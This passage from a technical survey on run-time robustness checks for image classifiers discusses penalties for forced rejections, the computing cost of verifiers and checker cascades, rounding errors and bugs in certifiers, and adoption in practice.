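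### Charging for forced rejections

Most measures of detectors count the rejection of an altered input as a success, so they do not capture forced rejections. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* reports that CCAT, an uncertified detector, rejected only 1.82% of unaltered MNIST digits and, by the usual measure, withstood attacks of size 0.4 on 75.50%. But changes no larger than 0.02 could make it reject 99.30% of the test digits.

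The paper proposes a loss for rejecting inputs that is highest when the input is unaltered and falls as the alteration grows. In one version, a rejection incurs the same loss as a wrong answer if the change is no larger than a chosen fraction of the budget ε, and no loss if it is larger. In another, the loss for rejecting a change of size s is (1 − s/ε)ᵗ, where t controls how quickly the loss falls. With t = 2 and ε = 0.5, the loss is 0.64 for rejecting an input moved by 0.1 and 0.04 for rejecting one moved by 0.4.

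The charge affects which check radius is best. Let α be the fraction of the budget within which a rejection counts as a failure. An input then succeeds if the system answers correctly after every change up to αε and never accepts a wrong answer after any change up to ε. The paper proves that with a check at r, the share of failures is no higher than the share of inputs that an attacker could make the unchecked classifier mislabel with a budget of

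max(αε + r, ε − r).

A wider check makes rejections easier to force but catches more wrong answers, so the first term grows with r and the second shrinks. The bound is lowest when the two terms are equal, at r = ε(1 − α)/2. This is the half check when α = 0. The radius falls to zero when α = 1, so a designer who counts every forced rejection as a failure does best with a robust classifier that always answers.

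The line example shows the effect for ε = 0.5 and α = ½, where a rejection counts as a failure if a change of 0.25 or less can cause it.

| Check radius | Inputs that fail |
|---|---|
| no check | 15.87% |
| 0.125 | 10.56% |
| 0.25 | 15.87% |
| 0.5 | 30.85% |

The full check does worse than no check by this measure, which counts a forced rejection of a slightly altered input as no better than an accepted attack. That weighting would be wrong for a malware scanner, where a missed attack may be far worse than a review.

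The paper also tests a detector that runs PGD around each input and rejects the input if the label changes. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, its average loss was 0.429, whether or not rejecting inputs perturbed by up to 5% of the budget counted as a failure. CCAT's loss rose from 0.723 to 1.000, the maximum, when such rejections counted. The new detector did less well when rejecting larger perturbations also added to the loss. On MNIST at 0.3 with t = 2, its best loss was 0.130, while a simple confidence threshold on an adversarially trained network achieved 0.075. Because PGD can miss a nearby decision boundary, none of these results is certified.

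Penalizing rejections less as the alteration grows makes sense if the aim is to encourage correct answers where possible, since slightly altered inputs are the easiest to classify. It reflects the operator's burden less well, because a review or a handover to a driver takes the same effort however large the alteration was.

### Computing time

A run-time check also has to finish in time. Mangal and colleagues argued in 2023 that only Lipschitz checks were fast enough, because the system can compute the network's Lipschitz constant once, before deployment. They considered randomized smoothing, constraint solving and methods based on linear relaxations too slow. They cited verifiers in the 2021 competition that needed up to five minutes per input and still finished on no more than 80% of inputs for a small, adversarially trained network.

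A system can save most of that time by running the slow verifier only when a fast one fails. In the example with a million inputs, checking the 50,095 flagged inputs would take about 174 days of machine time, or under two days on 100 machines. This could suit an app store, where an analyst's time is likely to cost much more than a machine's. In a car, the driver would still have to take over long before the verifier finished.

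*A Cascade of Checkers for Run-Time Certification of Local Robustness* proposes such a sequence for a single classifier. It combines a check that may fail to certify a safe input, a check that may miss a nearby boundary, and an exact check for inputs the first two leave undecided. In the paper's two case studies, the system rarely needed the exact check. The proposal is meant for autonomous systems, where switching to a fail-safe mode is highly undesirable. Like any complete verifier, the cascade still raises the forced alarms that Leino, Zhang and colleagues describe.

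When even this takes too long, *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) suggests checking inputs with strong heuristic attacks, as Marro's detector does, but this loses the guarantee. The attack only has to find a boundary within r, not the nearest adversarial example.

Slow checks give attackers another target. Lorenz and colleagues point out that someone who repeatedly triggers a computationally intensive fallback can overload the system. A time limit on each check prevents a few difficult inputs from blocking the queue, but results in more flags.

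### Rounding errors and faulty code

The guarantee also depends on arithmetic and software. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) searched for adversarial examples inside the certified radii of models whose weights they had not tampered with, where in theory there should be none. When they measured the size of each change with ordinary computer arithmetic, they succeeded on more than half of the inputs for random linear classifiers, up to 23% for a linear MNIST classifier and up to 15% for an MNIST neural network. The rates were lower, but still above zero, when they required the exact size of the change to lie within the radius.

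These rates come from a different test than Murray's 2026 search, which found no false certificates for ordinary networks at practical radii. Jin and colleagues attacked each input at the very edge of its own certified radius, where an error in the thirteenth decimal place can be enough to make the certificate false. A deployed system uses one fixed check radius, so a rounding error affects the decision only if it moves the computed radius across that value. Exceeding the budget by such a tiny amount would also matter little to most designers.

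Larger errors do matter, and those that Jin and colleagues exploited ranged from about 10⁻¹³ to 10³. Subtracting a small constant from every radius therefore doesn't reliably fix the problem, and they found that attacks were still possible after subtracting 0.1. They recommend interval arithmetic that always rounds its limits outwards, so that the computed radius is never too large, though the system may flag a few more inputs.

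Programming errors can be more serious than rounding. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found two such errors in the certifier published with GloRo networks. One made the computed Lipschitz constants far too small for networks with small weights. They rescaled the weights of an ordinary MNIST network with 98.45% accuracy, leaving its real sensitivity almost unchanged. The certifier then reported that the network was both correct and robust at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58 on 98.42% of test images. They found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the certified images.

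An operator would have seen this as a flagged-but-correct rate of 0.03%. The best single model in the cascades described earlier gave correct, certified answers for only 43.96% of MNIST digits at the same radius. A flag rate far below that of comparable networks is therefore a reason to suspect the certifier.

The second error made the software certify any input that got the same score for every class. An attacker who knew the network could search for such inputs. Tobler and colleagues found some for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 models, and the software certified these inputs at any radius.

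They responded by writing a new certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks proofs about the code. The program applies the tighter version of the GloRo check, which bounds the difference between each pair of class scores, and does not certify ties. It uses exact fractions instead of rounded numbers. The proof covers the program itself, so it rules out both errors found in the older certifier.

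The certifier handles only networks made of fully connected layers with ReLUs, and its proof does not cover some rounding problems. In particular, the network may compute its scores with rounded numbers before the certifier receives them. Murray's sabotaged networks exploited this gap.

### Use in practice

Mangal and colleagues, who favour certification, wrote in 2023 that certified defences were "not widely adopted" and that companies deployed models they knew adversarial examples could fool. Two years later, Cullen and colleagues still saw a gap between how researchers present these guarantees and how the systems perform in practice. Lorenz and colleagues' examples of a self-driving car and an app store are hypothetical.

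Regulation could encourage the use of run-time checks. In 2021, Lorenz and colleagues wrote that EU guidelines and legislation had adopted the idea of combining a model with a verifier and a fallback. They added that the rules proposed at the time would require a person to take over when a safety-critical system could not guarantee its reliability. Under such a rule, a person has to take over after each false alarm, which makes the flag rate important to manufacturers.

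Flag rates from benchmarks may be a poor guide to those costs. The test images usually come from the same source as the training images, but live inputs may be darker, more blurred or unfamiliar. An operator can measure the live rate before relying on the check by running it in the background and recording what it would have flagged. If attacks are rare, the operator does not need to know which inputs are attacks, because the overall flag rate will be close to the benign flag rate. In the example with a million inputs, the overall rate would be 5.01% and the benign rate 5%.
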